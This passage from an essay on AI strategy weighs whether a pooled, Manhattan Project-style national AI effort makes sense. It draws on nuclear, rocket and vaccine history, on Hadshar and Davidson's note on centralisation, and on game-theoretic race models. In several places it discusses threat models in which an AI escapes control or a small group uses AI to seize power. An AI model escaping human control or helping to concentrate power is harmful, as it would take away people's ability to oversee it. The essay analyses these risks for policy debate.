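Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be training their models to do well on the public questions, which would make the larger figure more accurate. Even ten months is only about a fifth of the time the Soviet Union took to follow the United States in testing an atomic bomb.

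Chessen and Martell conclude that trying to lock up knowledge about AI would probably fail and would hold back American progress. Comparisons of model scores cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A national project that released nothing would give its rivals less to learn from, so they would probably fall further behind. Its own citizens would also lose access to its best models.

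Chips are harder to copy than models. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a new chip factory may be as difficult to build as K-25 was. But restrictions on chip exports have not kept China far behind. Chessen and Martell think China can compensate by using older chips in larger numbers and more efficiently, and the United States has repeatedly loosened the restrictions.

### Merging competitors that already work

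Pooling atomic research in 1942 disrupted little, because it mostly meant giving scattered university groups money, factories and a common plan. Martin and Halina add that many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war allowed the government to gather them for one purpose. A pooled AI project, by contrast, would have to take apart companies that already have products, customers and their own ways of working. Some of their researchers would probably resign rather than move to a secret government laboratory.

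Earlier mergers of working teams had mixed results. In 1960 NASA, which wanted von Braun's rockets, took over his group from the Army, kept it together and gave it a larger job. In 1974 Glushko, who had opposed the N1 for more than a decade, took over the bureau that had built it and suspended the rocket within weeks. If the head of one AI company took control of the others, their projects could be suspended too.

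A merger would also leave people with unusual ideas fewer independent backers to approach. The loss might be modest, because the laboratories hire one another's staff and read the same papers, but they sometimes disagree about important questions. For example, xAI bet on very large training runs, while Anthropic kept most of its runs much smaller. A merged project could have tried both approaches only if its leaders had funded the one they believed in less.

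A national champion might not be good for the country. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that past governments that promoted national monopolies did not necessarily make their countries more competitive.

### One Western project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers how a single project would affect the speed of development, the pressure to race, the security of AI models and the concentration of power. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", but they are very uncertain and call the note rough.

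Combining the West's compute would speed up its AI development, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might also centralise its own AI development, perhaps more efficiently than the West. Even a small response would be enough to cancel a modest gain. Suppose a merger brings a milestone forward by six months for the United States, and China is three years from reaching it. If the merger prompts China to work 20% faster, China will need 30 months instead of 36, and the American lead will not have grown. China might also blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

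A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside it could still compete. Regulation might reduce the racing without combining the companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's models and want to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is less clear. If a single project widened the American lead, it would leave more time for safety work and could make the race less intense. But a government that had set up the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to slow down when safety required it.

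**Security.** A single AI project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them and better access to government protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and employees for spies to exploit than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson expect that its models would be harder to steal but that China would put more effort into stealing them. A merger might therefore do more to stop weaker thieves than China.

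**Power.** Their main worry is that nobody outside the project would have comparable AI, or enough expertise to notice if the project's leaders misused the AI. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models to the public, and it would be closer to the government than any one company is now. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize power. The government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting the project's legal rights. But such limits would be "easier to go back on" than competition, because they would depend on policy rather than on what companies must do to survive. Sah and Stiglitz saw a similar difficulty in any authority that promises not to interfere with its delegates.

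This last argument is the most persuasive, but its weight depends on the alternatives to a merger. If compute keeps shifting towards Anthropic and OpenAI, several projects may become two, and a merger would then add less concentration. The conclusion also depends on how someone ranks the dangers. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10% and note that many people put it higher. Someone who puts it higher, and who thinks only a single project could go slowly enough to be safe, could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger.

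They reject the view that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs might reduce the number of projects without reducing it to one, because two can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of a project. Governments can also be involved through contracts and partnerships, as they are with other weapons.

Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one central project and separate companies matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share nearly all its capabilities with private companies. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

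Gibbons also discusses the concentration of power, but she starts with the people who have it now. She compares the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who can decide to release models that other people might later use to cause great harm. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful on this point. Some members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to launch first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

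Gibbons is more critical of the Manhattan Project as a guide to policy. She thinks the risks of AI call for giving the government time and room to respond, which is nearly the opposite of a crash program. Her comparison also suggests a problem with pooling that she does not spell out. Moving the decision from several company heads to one official would make someone answerable to voters, but it would leave fewer people who could say no.

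### How rivals might respond

A national project might also provoke the countries it was supposed to outrun. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. That case rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia would regard an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. The United States could avoid that danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves.

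None of those conditions would help much. The argument for racing already assumes that rivals understand the stakes, and if they think they can win, the United States might lose. Secrecy looks unrealistic too. Germany never learned enough about the Manhattan Project to interfere with it, but a pooled AI project would need many gigawatts of power and much of the country's supply of advanced chips.

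Katzke and Futerman think a race would bring two further dangers. AI powerful enough to defeat a major army would also threaten its own country's survival if it escaped control, and a hurried program would have less time to prevent that. If the AI stayed under control, whoever commanded it would have enough power to overturn democracy at home.

They therefore treat the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. The table shows one country's payoffs in a made-up example, where higher numbers are better.

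| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose that holding back is worth 4 to a country if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if both race. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is greater than two-thirds. Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p on average, which is always more than 4p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the country races however much it trusts its rival. People who fear losing control of superintelligence tend to think the first set of payoffs applies, and people who think the winner could control it tend to think the second does.

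In a trust dilemma, inspections can help by making each side more confident in the other. But companies now train their most advanced models with much the same chips and staff that they use for ordinary products, so inspectors probably could not tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI as easily as Katzke and Futerman believe. If AI is a general input, the case for a Manhattan Project is weaker, but an agreement to avoid one is also harder to check.

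In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang predict that rivals would respond to a bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids, and call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the paper warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse, and compares this to "global Russian roulette".

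Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack is therefore probably too weak to deter a project in its early years, and might become serious only when the project was close to success and both sides were most afraid.

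Aschenbrenner replied to such warnings that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its AI safe, while a country in a close race could not. The logic is sound, but it depends on leaders slowing down when they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. The Manhattan Project isn't encouraging either, since Los Alamos kept working at full speed after Germany surrendered, although the war with Japan gave it another reason to continue.

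### What the comparison gets right

Several features of the older programs carry over to AI. One is that nobody knows which technical approach will work best, just as Conant did not know which enrichment method would be fastest. Chessen and Martell observe that companies have invested heavily in Transformer-based models, and they want the government to fund alternatives in case China finds a better approach. Five companies that rely on similar designs could all fail for the same reason, as could three vaccines that use the same technology. Supporting a few unusual projects would cost far less than merging the large companies, and nobody would have to predict which design will win.

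A program also benefits from having someone who can move a scarce resource to where it will do the most good. Companies already rent computing power from one another, so AI needs a Groves less than the Uranverein did. But chips go to whoever can pay most, and safety researchers and university groups usually can't. A government could buy computing time for them, or give several companies the security against foreign spies that none would pay for alone. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* suggests as a model the vaccine program, which let companies keep their own designs.

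The quarrel over the N1's engines has a clear parallel in any system of AI regulation. The Keldysh Commission reached a unanimous and probably correct decision on propellants, but nobody made Glushko carry it out. A body that approved or refused large training runs, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, would face the same problem if a company could ignore it, move the work abroad or appeal to a friendly politician. It would need inspectors and penalties, and would have to use them even against the company that the armed forces relied on most, which the Soviet Union failed to do with Glushko. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" has no power to inspect or penalize companies.

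The most worrying similarity is the risk of racing against a rival that isn't really competing. Germany decided against a crash program in June 1942, when Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The Manhattan Project grew to its full size after that. The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when it rushed to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which had decided not to build large numbers of long-range missiles.

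American fears about Chinese AI may be another example. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is now racing to superintelligence, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also report another scholar's conclusion that people connected with the United States created almost all of the story of a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government treats them as vital to national security. But China could start racing if it became convinced that the United States was.

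None of this proves that China is not racing, because the evidence is mostly public and a serious program might well be secret. Chinese companies are also much closer to the best American models than Germany was to a bomb, so they could join a race quickly. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons the scientists kept going, and found them "eerily similar" to the arguments of today's AI developers.

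The Allies had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb in 1942, but they were slow to find out how little progress Germany had made. Today the United States can download China's leading open-weight models and test them within hours of their release. It is much harder for it to learn what Chinese laboratories don't release, or whether the Chinese government would agree to restrain AI development.
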